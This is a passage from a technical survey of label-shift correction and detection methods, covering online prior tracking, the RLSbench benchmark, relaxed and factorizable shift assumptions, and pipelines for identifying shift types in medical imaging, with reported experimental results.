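| Best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight | 10.24 | 10.25 | 10.24 | 10.24 | 25.56 |
| Average of all past estimates | 10.36 | 10.27 | 10.25 | 10.33 | 25.62 |
| Window of 100 | 10.19 | 12.15 | 8.85 | 8.46 | 30.14 |
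| Window of 1,000 | 9.52 | 10.25 | 11.16 | 7.84 | 26.09 |
| Window of 10,000 | 9.53 | 10.26 | 10.26 | 10.83 | 25.87 |
| Gradient descent | 9.75 | 10.24 | 10.21 | 10.05 | 25.70 |

A window did very well when it was much shorter than the time between switches and badly when it was as long as that time. This is probably because a window that long holds only images from the old class mix just after a switch. Wu and colleagues recommend gradient descent because it never did much worse than the best fixed weights, but it hardly did better than them on the switching streams.

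On the real stream, adaptation reduced error by at most 1.7 points, and no method beat the best fixed weights by more than a few hundredths of a point. The window of 100 papers did worse than no adaptation, probably because 100 is too few to estimate 23 class proportions. Most of the benefit seems to have come from correcting one lasting difference between the old and new papers, and tracking changes over time added almost nothing.

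### Regret against a moving comparison

*Regret* is a program's total loss minus that of a comparison chosen with hindsight. Wu and colleagues used *static regret*, which compares their method with the best fixed set of weights, and proved that the average regret per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds. The proof for gradient descent assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which they checked only empirically.

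Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, object to both parts of this. The loss counts mistakes after picking the most probable class, so it is unlikely to be convex. The comparison is also too weak. A fixed flu classifier tuned to the whole year's average is wrong in winter and wrong in summer, and matching it is not much of an achievement. They use *dynamic regret* instead, which compares the program in each round with the best classifier for that round:

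Σ_t R_t(φ_t) − Σ_t min_φ R_t(φ)

R_t(φ) is the true average loss in round t. No method can keep this small if the prior jumps about arbitrarily, so the guarantee depends on how far the prior moves in total:

V_T = Σ_t Σ_y |q_t(y) − q_{t−1}(y)|

If prevalence rises from 1% to 5% each winter and falls back by summer, the shares of sick and healthy patients each change by 0.04 twice a year. V_T, the sum of the absolute changes, therefore grows by 0.16 a year.

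Bai and colleagues update the parameters of the classifier itself, with a smooth convex loss. The estimated prior can contain negative shares, as in the one-patient example, so the estimated loss may not be convex. But its expected value is, and that is enough for the proof. They show that the expected dynamic regret is at most of order

V_T^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

unless the prior barely moves, in which case it is of order √T. Per round, the excess loss is of order (V_T/T)^(1/3), the cube root of the average movement per round. To halve the excess, the prior would have to move eight times more slowly. If it keeps moving at the same pace for ever, the bound on the average excess never shrinks, however long the stream.

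The estimation error scales with the cube root of the drift because a longer window reduces noise but increases lag. If the prior moves by δ per round, a window of w rounds gives an error of about 1/√w from noise and about δw from lag. These are equal when w is about δ^(−2/3), which makes each about δ^(1/3). This rate is the best possible in the worst case.

The best step size is proportional to (V_T/T)^(1/3), but V_T is unknown. Bai and colleagues' algorithm, ATLAS, avoids the choice by running several copies of gradient descent in parallel, each with twice the step size of the one before. For 10,000 rounds, nine copies are enough. ATLAS averages their parameters, giving more weight to copies whose estimated loss has been low, and achieves the same guarantee without knowing V_T. Every update recomputes the loss on the labelled source data, so these data must stay available during deployment.

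They simulated four kinds of drift over 10,000 rounds. Linear drift is slow and steady, square drift alternates abruptly, sine drift oscillates smoothly, and Bernoulli drift changes fast with no regular pattern. These are the error rates on synthetic data with 100 inputs per round:

| | Linear | Square | Sine | Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed original classifier | 7.87% | 7.87% | 7.34% | 7.79% |
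| Average of all past estimates | 4.70% | 6.50% | 6.36% | 6.60% |
| Gradient descent, one step size | 5.35% | 6.17% | 6.37% | 5.46% |
| ATLAS | 5.44% | 4.27% | 5.75% | 4.04% |

ATLAS helped most where the prior changed quickly. Plain averaging beat it under linear drift. An extended version, ATLAS-ADA, uses a guess about the next prior, for example that last season's pattern will repeat. With such a guess, the error under square drift fell from 4.27% to 3.39%.

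On CIFAR-10 with Bernoulli drift and 10 inputs per round, the fixed classifier had an error rate of 20.8%, compared with 14.8% for ATLAS-ADA. Bai and colleagues also tested the methods on one naturally occurring data stream, in which a classifier used a phone's sensors to recognise six ways of moving. Both versions of ATLAS had lower error than the other methods throughout.

### Tracking the prior and leaving the classifier alone

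Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, drop the gradient steps. They estimate the prior from each round's outputs and pass these noisy estimates to an online regression algorithm to track the prior as it changes. The algorithm keeps running averages that started at different times and gives more weight to those that have recently predicted well. In effect, the averaging window lengthens while the prior is steady and shortens after a jump. They then use the estimated prior to rescale the original classifier's probabilities, as in the Bayes correction.

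This works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, including decision trees, because the proof no longer needs the loss to be convex in the classifier's parameters. Regret grows at the same V_T^(1/3) × T^(2/3) rate, with a larger constant when the confusion matrix is close to singular. An error in the confusion matrix repeats in every round, so the theory assumes that the number of rounds is at most of the order of the square root of the number of labelled source examples. Taken literally, this means that 1,000 rounds would need about a million labelled examples. The method worked on CIFAR-10 with 50,000, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

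With 1,000 rounds of 10 inputs and Bernoulli drift on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 16% for the unadapted classifier, 13% for ATLAS, 11% for the average of all past estimates, and 10% for Baby and colleagues' method. Under sine drift, their method and the average tied at 11%. In Bai and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10 with Bernoulli drift, ATLAS had beaten the average, with an error rate of 15.0% against 17.1%. Baby and colleagues gave the methods less held-out labelled data than the earlier studies had, which may be why the order reversed. Methods that update a classifier's parameters need more of this data than methods that only rescale its outputs, and their error rates fell as the amount of data grew.

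Rescaling with the true prior in every round outperformed all of these methods, bringing the CIFAR-10 error down to 5.4%. The best method achieved a little over half of that improvement. On arXiv papers with simulated Bernoulli drift, the error was 23% without adaptation, 19% with their method and 7.7% with the true prior.

### A Dirichlet prior, and a moving threshold

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) adapts the EM algorithm to streams. The batch version, FMAPLS, places a Dirichlet distribution over the possible class shares, which works like adding imaginary patients of each class to EM's fractional counts. Earlier work added the same number for every class, but FMAPLS re-estimates the numbers in each iteration, in proportion to the current class shares. The online version adjusts its estimate after every input, so the work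 per step depends on the number of classes and not on the amount of past data. A large value of the constant c makes these adjustments smaller and convergence slower, while a small value gives faster but less accurate estimates.

They trained on deliberately unbalanced data and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true priors. On ImageNet, with target priors drawn at α = 1, the divergence was 0.173 for FMAPLS, 0.202 for the online version, 0.227 for the best earlier method and 0.335 for BBSE. Their accuracies, in the same order, were 52.1%, 51.9%, 50.4% and 50.7%. With milder imbalance on CIFAR-100, the online version was slightly worse than the best earlier method.

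In these experiments the images arrived one at a time, but the target prior stayed fixed. They therefore test how efficiently the method estimates a constant prior from a stream, and provide no evidence about drift. The estimates took 1,500 to 2,000 images to settle for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 or more for ImageNet, so they would probably lag behind a prior that changed appreciably over that many images.

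*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) handles two classes by keeping the score fixed and moving the threshold as the prior changes. The score is the likelihood ratio, p(x|sick)/p(x|healthy), which does not depend on the prior. For a flagged patient in the 90/90 example it is 9. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule is to diagnose disease when the ratio exceeds (1 − prevalence)/prevalence. That threshold is 3 at a prevalence of 25% and 19 at 5%, so the same patient would be diagnosed as sick in a month with 25% prevalence but not in a month with 5%. "Bregman-calibrated" refers to the training loss, which belongs to a family, including squared error, that is minimized by predicting the true class probability. The ratio is computed from that probability and the training prior.

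The method, OBIL, updates its estimated prevalence with every input, using a moving average of two signals: the current patient's corrected probability of disease and the share of the last 100 patients whose ratio exceeds 1. When the true prevalence jumped from 3% to 12% in a simulation, the estimate took 30 to 50 steps to catch up. On small medical and biological datasets, OBIL beat BBSE when the rare class became four times rarer than in training, with F1 scores of 0.68 against 0.61 on mammography data and 0.48 against 0.42 on yeast proteins. The learning rate involved the usual trade-off, and F1 on the yeast data was highest at an intermediate value (0.55 at a rate of 0.001, 0.63 at 0.05 and 0.58 at 0.2).

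The regret bound of order √(T log T) stated in the abstract holds only if the prior is constant and the likelihood ratios become exact. Otherwise the bound includes terms for drift and for errors in the ratios, both of which grow in proportion to T. The proof that the estimated prevalence converges also treats the second signal as nearly unbiased whenever the ratios are accurate. But that signal is the raw share flagged, which is 10.8% in the 90/90 example at 1% prevalence, however accurate the ratios. The method also depends on calibration, and BBSE did better once the expected calibration error reached about 0.20.

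Every method here takes its error rates or likelihood ratios from source data and assumes they stay constant throughout the stream. Suppose a software update to a scanner raises the 90/90 test's false-alarm rate from 10% to 15% while prevalence stays at 1%. The flagged share rises from 10.8% to 15.75%, and a tracker using the old rates would estimate that prevalence had risen to 7%. Alsulaimawi simulated a change in appearance by adding random noise to the inputs, and F1 on the mammography data fell from 0.82 to 0.61 at a noise level of 0.3.

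## Benchmarks where the appearance of each class changes too

Whatever makes a disease more common often also changes how it looks, so pure label shift is probably rare. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COVID-19. While the share of people testing positive rose and fell during the epidemic, doctors changed their treatments, the age of the infected population shifted, and the virus mutated. The label shift assumption fails completely in some applications, for instance when a classifier trained on computer-generated images is used on photographs, because none of the photographs could have come from the source distribution.

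### Relaxed label shift

*Relaxed label shift* allows the class prior to change freely and p(x|y) to change a little. Formally, for some small ε and some measure D of the distance between two distributions, every class y must satisfy

D( p_s(x|y), p_t(x|y) ) ≤ ε

One option for D is total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. Then the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f of a two-class classifier can each move by at most ε, so the error of the two-class correction with unlimited data is at most ε/(h − f). If ε is 0.05, the estimated prevalence can be off by about 6 points for the 90/90 test, and by 50 points for the poor classifier with a 60% hit rate and a 50% false-alarm rate.

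Another option, a version of Wasserstein distance, requires that one distribution can be turned into the other by moving each input at most ε. This constraint gives no such guarantee, because a slight change to every image could push many of them across the classifier's decision boundary.

Garg and colleagues mention both options but measure neither, because a small ε is hard to verify from a finite sample. In their experiments, the change in p(x|y) is whatever difference exists between two datasets. Researchers disagree about how small such differences are. RLSbench counts a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10 among its milder changes. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) concludes from visual inspection that such a set may differ too much from the original, and alters the test images artificially to control the amount of change.

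With several source sites, a method can also relax the assumption for some of them. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) lets a fraction of the source sites be corrupted in any way.

### How RLSbench works

Garg and colleagues used 14 datasets, 11 of images, two of tables and one of text. Each has a source and several targets that differ from it in a natural or simulated way:

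- Camelyon has tissue slides with and without tumours. The source is three hospitals and the targets include two others.
- FMoW has satellite images from 2002 to 2013 as its source and later images as targets.
- DomainNet moves from photographs to paintings, sketches and clip art, Office-Home from product photographs to other styles, and VisDA from computer-generated images to real ones.
- Four datasets drawn from ImageNet use different subtypes of the same classes at the source and the target.
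- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 add effects such as frost or fog to the images.
- The tabular datasets cover hospital readmissions and the incomes of adults in three US states, with later years as targets. The text dataset covers toxic comments on different sets of online articles.

There are 56 source-target pairs in all. They include held-out data from each source, for which label shift holds exactly.

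The original datasets had little or no change in the class prior, so Garg and colleagues created one by resampling the target. They drew its prior from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter for each class is α times the class's original share, with α set to 10, 3, 1 or 0.5, and they also kept the original prior. With two draws per setting, this gives 56 × 5 × 2 = 560 pairs. These values of α are not comparable with those in the earlier simulations, where every class had parameter α. In a balanced ten-class dataset, α = 1 here gives each class a parameter of 0.1, which was the severe setting in Zhang's experiments, and even α = 10 makes every possible mix equally likely.

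They trained more than 30,000 models to compare 13 adaptation methods with a classifier trained only on source data. Most of the methods belong to three families:

- *Domain alignment* tries to make the classifier's internal features look the same at both sites. In DANN, the best-known version, a second network learns to predict which site an input came from, and training adjusts the features until that prediction fails. CDANN also shows the second network the classifier's predictions.
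- *Self-training* uses the classifier's own predictions on target inputs, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true labels. FixMatch does this only for confident predictions, and trains the classifier to give the same answer on a distorted copy of the image.
- *Test-time adaptation* keeps the source classifier and adjusts a few of its internal settings on target inputs. BN-adapt, for example, recomputes the averages that the network uses to rescale its signals.

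Garg and colleagues chose settings and stopping points by accuracy on held-out source data, because a real target has no labels to check against. Earlier studies had often used target labels instead. When Garg and colleagues used target labels to choose the stopping point, accuracy rose by about 2 points on image data and about 8 on tabular data, which is large compared with most of the differences between methods.

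### Why adaptation can make things worse

When the class proportions stayed the same or changed little, the adaptation methods often beat the unadapted classifier. On images at α = 1 and 0.5, their performance dropped, often below that of the unadapted classifier. The exception was Noisy Student, a self-training method that trains a new network after each round of pseudo-labelling.

In an extra test on Office-Home, the ranking of two methods reversed when the class mix changed. SENTRY, a self-training method designed for this setting, had an accuracy of 78.1% when moving from product photographs to everyday ones with the original class mix, compared with 71.4% for FixMatch. At α = 0.5, SENTRY's accuracy fell to 65.3% and FixMatch's rose to 75.5%.

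Domain alignment fails when class proportions differ between sites because it forces the classifier to flag the same share of patients at both. Suppose half of the source patients are sick and a classifier labels every source patient correctly. If its features have the same distribution at both sites, it also flags half of the target patients. If only 10% of target patients are sick, at least 40% of its answers there are wrong, and better alignment cannot reduce that minimum.

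*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) turned this into a theorem for two classes. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended it to any number of classes and to CDANN. Write D_JS for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. If the features match perfectly and the source error is zero, the target error is at least

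½ D_JS( p_s(y), p_t(y) )

In the example, this lower bound on the error is at most about 7%, so the theorem is much weaker than the count. But its general form also covers imperfect alignment, and it shows that the lower bound rises as alignment improves.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues saw the same thing during training. On handwritten digits with unequal class mixes, DANN's accuracy fell after a few passes through the data, as classes overrepresented at the target merged with underrepresented ones. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (2026) reports a similar result for particle energies. When only the mix of energies differed between sites, a network without adaptation did as well as on matched data, and alignment made predictions worse.

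### The two-step remedy

The remedy in RLSbench removes the difference in priors during training and puts it back at the end. It works with almost any adaptation method:

1. **Resample.** Balance the source so that every class is equally common. Before each pass through the data, label the target inputs with the current classifier and resample them so that every predicted class is equally common too. Then run one pass of the adaptation method.
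2. **Reweight.** After training, estimate the target prior and multiply the classifier's probabilities by it, as in the Bayes correction. Garg and colleagues used RLLS, the regularised confusion-matrix estimator, unless they say otherwise.

If the pseudo-labels are right, both samples are balanced, and the adaptation method only has to handle the change in appearance. If they are wrong, the target sample is balanced across the pseudo-labels but not across the true classes. A class that the classifier never predicts has no pseudo-labeled examples to resample.

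Garg and colleagues report that the two steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when class proportions shifted a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when they stayed the same. The gains are much smaller when averaged over all shift severities. This table shows average accuracy (%) on the 11 image datasets.

| Method | No correction | Reweighting only | Resampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
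| Source data only | 68.9 | 69.0 | not run | not run |
| BN-adapt | 69.7 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 70.9 |
| DANN | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 71.8 |
| CDANN | 71.4 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 72.3 |
| FixMatch | 73.4 | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.1 |
| Noisy Student | 69.7 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 69.6 |

The best method depends on the dataset. On Camelyon, BN-adapt with both resampling and reweighting reached 89.3%, compared with 77.0% for the unadapted classifier. On the satellite images, the same two steps lowered DANN from 60.1% to 54.5% and CDANN from 60.8% to 55.2%. Resampling caused the drop, since reweighting alone raised both by about a point. The best result on those images, 70.3%, came from the unadapted classifier with reweighting.

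Reweighting alone also gave most of the benefit on text and tabular data. It raised the unadapted classifier from 86.8% to 89.1% on toxic comments and from 77.4% to 80.0% on incomes, and no adaptation method beat the reweighted classifier by more than 0.8 points. A developer with this kind of data could reasonably skip adaptation.

### How well the estimators recovered the prior

RLSbench compares three estimators: RLLS, maximum likelihood (MLLS), and a plain average of the classifier's probabilities on the target. Garg and colleagues plot the errors but do not tabulate them. On all three kinds of data, they report that the corrected estimators are worth using when the class proportions have shifted a lot, while the plain average is competitive when the shift is small. This matches the simulations of pure label shift, where correcting a small shift mostly added noise.

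The quality of the classifier also mattered. On images, RLLS was more accurate with an adapted classifier than with the unadapted one at every severity except α = 0.5. On tabular data, adapted classifiers gave better estimates under severe shifts, while on text the unadapted classifier did slightly better.

The accuracies show where estimation probably failed. Reweighting with a good estimate of the prior should raise accuracy, but it lowered the unadapted classifier's accuracy on three image datasets:

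| Dataset | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 50.5% | 48.2% |
| Office-Home | 59.4% | 57.9% |
| VisDA | 53.4% | 52.1% |

These are also the three image datasets on which that classifier was least accurate to begin with, and in all three the kind of picture changes. On the other eight, reweighting helped by 0.3 to 1.3 points. The ε/(h − f) bound would suggest this pattern, because p(x|y) changes a lot in the three datasets and a classifier that separates the classes poorly magnifies the resulting error.

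Garg and colleagues conclude that success depends on how p(x|y) changes, and that nobody has yet described mathematically how the estimators behave when the label shift assumption fails. They also found a gap between their results and an oracle's.

### What the sampled priors leave out

Because Garg and colleagues drew the target priors themselves, they could vary the prior and hold the change in appearance fixed. But this makes the two changes unrelated, so within a target dataset, a class looks the same whether it makes up 1% of the sample or 60%. During the COVID-19 epidemic, by contrast, the same events changed both the number of cases and what the cases looked like.

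The connection can affect the estimate. If a disease spreads mainly through mild cases, which a test catches less often, the correction underestimates the prevalence, as it did for the younger patients in the earlier example. Every such outbreak would bias the estimate downward, whereas a benchmark that pairs priors and appearances at random produces errors in both directions. Random draws within a class also leave its mix of spurious attributes unchanged.

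Sampling sets the class proportions in RLSbench, even in its hospital datasets. Other benchmarks also construct their shifts. For example, *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) uses a version of Office-Home in which the class proportions at the source and the target follow opposite curves. Garg and colleagues hope to extend RLSbench with healthcare and self-driving data in which both the class proportions and the appearance of each class change over time and between places.

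### Generalised label shift

Relaxed label shift describes the problem but gives no method for solving it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proposed an assumption that does. Let z = g(x) be a representation of the input, such as the internal features of a network. *Generalised label shift* holds for g if, for every class,

p_s(z|y) = p_t(z|y)

The inputs may look quite different. For example, two sets of handwritten digits may differ in style, but the outline of a 7 might still be roughly the same in both.

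The confusion-matrix estimator still works under this assumption. Within each true class, a classifier that uses only z makes each kind of mistake at the same rate at both sites, so b = Cw holds as before. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also proved that the gap between the source and target error rates is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the sum of the absolute changes in class shares, multiplied by the classifier's error rate on its worst class. The second covers changes in how often the classifier confuses one class with another, and it is zero under generalised label shift.

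It is hard to find g without target labels. A constant g always satisfies the definition but is useless. Tachet des Combes and colleagues modified DANN to align the target features with the source features after weighting each source example by w(y), and re-estimated the weights after every pass through the data. Matching the weighted distributions is necessary for generalised label shift but does not guarantee it. If g gave target cats the features of source dogs, and target dogs the features of source cats, the two distributions could match perfectly with every predicted label wrong. Their proof that matching is enough assumes that each class occupies its own region of the feature space, and the same region at both sites, which nobody can check without target labels.

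On four standard image benchmarks, the weighted version of DANN beat the original by 1.2 to 2.7 points. When 70% of the images in half of the source classes were removed, its lead grew to between 5.6 and 9.3 points. Most of the gain came from weighting the alignment. On the unbalanced digits, weighting only the classification loss raised accuracy from 83.2% to 84.5%, while weighting only the alignment raised it to 94.4%.

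Results on RLSbench were less favourable. Across its image datasets, the weighted DANN averaged 70.8% accuracy and the original 70.9%, while the weighted CDANN averaged 71.5% and the original 71.4%. Under severe shifts, both weighted methods often did worse than the unadapted classifier. Tachet des Combes and colleagues may have found better results partly because they reported the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, which requires target labels. Garg and colleagues suggest another reason, that importance weights lose their effect in large networks, as Byrd and Lipton found.

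### Factorizable joint shift

He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, start from the ratio of the two joint distributions and assume that it splits into one factor for the input and one for the class:

p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y) = U(x) V(y)

If U is 1 everywhere, this is label shift, and if V is 1 everywhere, it is covariate shift. The paper's example is a hospital whose patients are both sicker and richer than the general population. A program trained there to predict health from wealth learns from data biased in both ways.

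They tested a method for this setting on simulated data of that kind, scoring its predictions of the target labels by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The method scored 0.626, compared with 0.765 for a model trained only on source data and 0.600 for one trained on target labels. Methods that assumed covariate shift, label shift or generalised label shift all scored about 0.77. The test was small, and it suited the method because the method limits U to a few distinct values and the true U in the simulation had two.

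Some such limit is necessary because unlabelled data cannot separate U from V. Suppose the 90/90 test, with a source prevalence of 10%, flags 30% of target patients instead of the expected 18%. Under label shift, prevalence has risen to 25%, and a flagged patient has a 75% chance of being sick. Under covariate shift, the target site has more patients of the kind the test flags, but a flagged patient's chance of being sick is still 50%, and prevalence is 15.9%. Both explanations fit the data exactly. If U and V can both vary freely, every other prevalence between 0 and 100% fits too.

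Dirk Tasche proved in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) that, when there are two classes, knowing the target's prevalence is enough to determine the corrected class probabilities. In this example, if a survey estimated the prevalence at 20%, a flagged patient would have a 62% chance of being sick.

Without a survey, an extra assumption is needed. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche requires U to average 1 within each class at the source. V is then the ordinary importance weight, and the EM algorithm can estimate it. In the 90/90 example, this requirement forces U to be 1 for both test results, which reduces the problem to label shift and gives the estimate of 25% again. Tasche also shows that generalised label shift implies this restricted form of factorizable joint shift if the representation keeps all the information in the input that helps predict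 the class. He therefore suggests that developers might skip the search for a representation and run EM on the original inputs.

EM can also give more than one answer when the label is numerical. In an example from Tasche, the label follows a bell curve and the input has two possible values, one of which rises from 16% of cases to 40%. He ran EM from three starting guesses. All three runs reproduced the 40% almost exactly but ended with visibly different label distributions. The data gave no reason to prefer any of them, and Tasche's default of starting from the source distribution is a convention.

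## Tests that detect a shift and identify its kind

Lipton and colleagues suggest testing for a shift first and correcting only if one has probably occurred, because correcting when there is no shift mostly adds sampling error.

### The output test

Under the confusion-matrix estimator's three assumptions, the first of which is label shift, the predicted shares change if and only if the prior changes. A two-sample test on the classifier's outputs is therefore enough to detect a change in the prior. Such a test checks whether two samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Comparing outputs is much easier than comparing X-rays, because two-sample tests lose power quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

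The test needs fewer target patients when the classifier is more accurate. If prevalence rises from 10% to 15%, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 22% of patients instead of 18%, and about 760 target patients are enough to detect the change with 80% power at a 5% significance level. A classifier with 60% sensitivity and 50% specificity flags 51.5% instead of 51%, so the test needs about 78,000.

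Lipton and colleagues tried the output test on MNIST digits, removing some of the fives from the source. False alarms occurred at the chosen rate when they removed none. When they removed half, the test detected the change more often than a test that compared the images themselves, and nearly as often as one that used the true labels, which nobody would have in practice.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, then tried the output test on changes outside its theory. They altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images in several ways and compared eight ways of summarising an image before testing, including raw pixels, compressed versions and classifier outputs. The best method overall compared the predicted probabilities of each class separately, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. These are its detection rates for some of the changes, averaged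 over several severities:

| Change to the target | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some or all of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Images moderately rotated, moved and enlarged | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Both | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint noise added | 3% | 10% | 10% |

A test derived for label shift detected altered images more easily than an altered class mix. The comparison slightly favors the image changes, because removal affected only one class in ten, while the image changes affected up to all of the images.

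A detected shift may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between MNIST's own training and test sets, where the training sixes lean slightly to the right, but the difference did not hurt the classifier. To judge whether a shift was harmful, they trained a second classifier to tell source images from target images, took the images it most confidently assigned to the target, and checked the original classifier against their true labels. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample.

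### Why an alarm does not reveal its cause

A fixed classifier's outputs can change only if its inputs change, but the inputs can change for many reasons. Suppose the 90/90 test, which flagged 18% of patients at the source, flags 22% at the target. The increase could come from prevalence rising from 10% to 15%, or from a new scanner raising the false-alarm rate from 10% to 14.4% while prevalence stays at 10%.

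*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) shows that the meaning of an alarm depends on which distribution is assumed fixed. Any deviation from the expected distribution must come from the class prior if p(x|y) is fixed, or from p(y|x) if p(x) is fixed. The alarm does not test which assumption holds.

In practice, changing scanners can shift a classifier's output scores. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a model to detect breast cancer and set its cut-off on images from one manufacturer's scanner, so that sensitivity equalled specificity. On another manufacturer's scanner the AUC held up, but the cut-off no longer suited the scores, and Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.295. Rescaling the new scores to match the distribution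 of scores from the first scanner raised the index to 0.651. A simulated software update that sharpened the images also upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity.

This rescaling attributes any difference between the two output distributions to the scanner. Yet *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* describes the same method as a way to detect prevalence shift, on the grounds that the difference should be zero when prevalence has not changed. Each interpretation is correct only if the other kind of change is absent.

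A mistake in either direction does harm. Suppose prevalence rises from 10% to 25%, so that the 90/90 test flags 30% of patients, and someone attributes the increase to the scanner. Rescaling would bring the flagged share back to 18%. Even if every flagged patient were sick, the program would catch only 18 of every 25 sick patients, so its sensitivity would fall from 90% to at most 72%.

Correcting for label shift can worsen calibration when the shift is of another kind. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) applied a label-shift correction to a pneumonia classifier on PadChest, a set of chest X-rays from Spain. When they raised pneumonia prevalence from 3% to 20%, the correction restored calibration and recovered the true prevalence. When they raised one scanner's share of the images from 40% to 90%, calibration was much worse with the correction than without it. The correction also failed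 when they made both changes at once.

### Checking whether the reweighted source matches the target

Lipton and colleagues proposed a check on the label-shift assumption that needs no target labels. It estimates the weights, applies them to the source examples, and compares the result with the target's unlabelled inputs, which should match it under label shift. Its measure of the difference is

‖ (1/n) Σ_i ŵ(y_i) k(φ(x_i), ·) − (1/m) Σ_j k(φ(x′_j), ·) ‖²

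Here x_i and y_i are source inputs and their labels, and x′_j are target inputs. The function φ turns an input into a shorter list of features, and the kernel k scores how similar two lists are. Each sum gives a sample's average similarity to any possible input. If label shift holds, sampling error and the error in ŵ should roughly account for the difference between the sums. A much larger difference is evidence that p(x|y) has changed.

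The features must contain information the estimator hasn't used. If φ returns only the predicted label and the weights come from solving b = Cw, the two sides agree automatically. In the example above, the estimator accounts for a flagged share of 22% by setting prevalence to 15%, even if the scanner caused the rise.

Even with perfect features, some changes can't be detected from unlabeled target data. Suppose a scanner fault makes 5% of healthy patients' X-rays look exactly like those of pneumonia patients. If the true prevalence is 10%, the target images have the same distribution as source images would at 14.5% prevalence. The check then finds a perfect match and the estimated prevalence is 14.5%, no matter how many images are collected. A match therefore cannot establish label shift, though a mismatch can count against it. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019)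 notes more generally that nobody can verify assumptions of this kind without target labels.

### A pipeline that identifies the kind of shift

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2025), built the same idea into a procedure that classifies shifts as prevalence shift, covariate shift, or a mixture of the two. They use "covariate shift" loosely, for any change in the images caused by a new scanner or a different mix of patients. The stricter sense used earlier also requires p(y|x) to stay the same, which cannot be verified from unlabelled images.

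The pipeline needs the classifier, a labelled *reference set* from the source, and unlabelled images from the target. It also needs an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features. The encoder learned from unlabelled images, so its features describe the image in general and not just the signs of one disease. The steps are:

1. **Test the outputs and the features.** Compare the predicted probabilities of each class at the two sites, and separately compare the image features with a kernel test. Allow for the number of tests. If nothing is significant, report no shift.
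2. **Estimate the target's prevalence** from the classifier's calibrated probabilities, as the maximum-likelihood method does.
3. **Resample the reference set** so that its class mix matches the estimate.
4. **Compare the features again.** If the difference is no longer significant, report prevalence shift. If it is still significant, the images themselves must have changed.
5. **Compare the outputs again.** If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, report a mixture of the two shifts. Otherwise, report covariate shift alone.

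Both kinds of test are needed because each detects shifts that the other tends to miss. Output tests were significantly better at detecting prevalence shift, and most feature tests were much better at detecting changes of scanner or patient mix. With 1,000 target X-rays from PadChest, the feature test detected 65% of prevalence shifts and 100% of changes in scanner or in the share of women. The output test detected an average of 60% across the three kinds of shift, and the two tests together detected close to 100%. With 250 mammography examinations, the output test detected 25% of scanner changes, while feature tests using any trained encoder detected at least 80%.

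Earlier work had favoured tests on model outputs. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) tested three detectors, and Roschewitz and colleagues report that the feature test was the least accurate. The choice of encoder may explain the disagreement. Encoders trained without labels detected subtle changes much better than those trained to classify, and one trained only on everyday photographs sometimes did better than one trained on the same type of medical image.

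### How often the pipeline was right

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the pipeline on three types of image:

- PadChest has chest X-rays from two scanners, with pneumonia in 4% of them. The test shifts raised prevalence to as much as 30% and changed the shares of women and of each scanner.
- EMBED has mammograms from six scanners in the United States. The classifier sorts breasts into four classes of density.
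- The retinal set combines photographs from the United States, India and France, some of them taken with phones. The classifier detects diabetic eye disease.

The evaluation used 200 random samples for each setting and measured how often the pipeline identified the correct kind of shift. With 500 target images, or 250 examinations for mammography, it was correct on average for 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixed shifts. Smaller shifts needed larger samples. When there was no shift, the detectors raised false alarms about 5% of the time, as designed, though the output test did so somewhat more often on mammograms.

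These figures are impressive for a method that uses no target labels, but accuracy on mixed shifts matters most, because pure label shift is probably rare. If 20 of every 100 shifts at real hospitals were pure prevalence shifts and 80 were mixed, the pipeline would correctly report about 18 prevalence shifts. It would also misjudge about 20 of the mixed shifts, and if it reported all of those as prevalence shifts, about half of its prevalence shift reports would be wrong. Each wrong report could lead users to apply the correction that failed on the mixed shift in the PadChest experiment.

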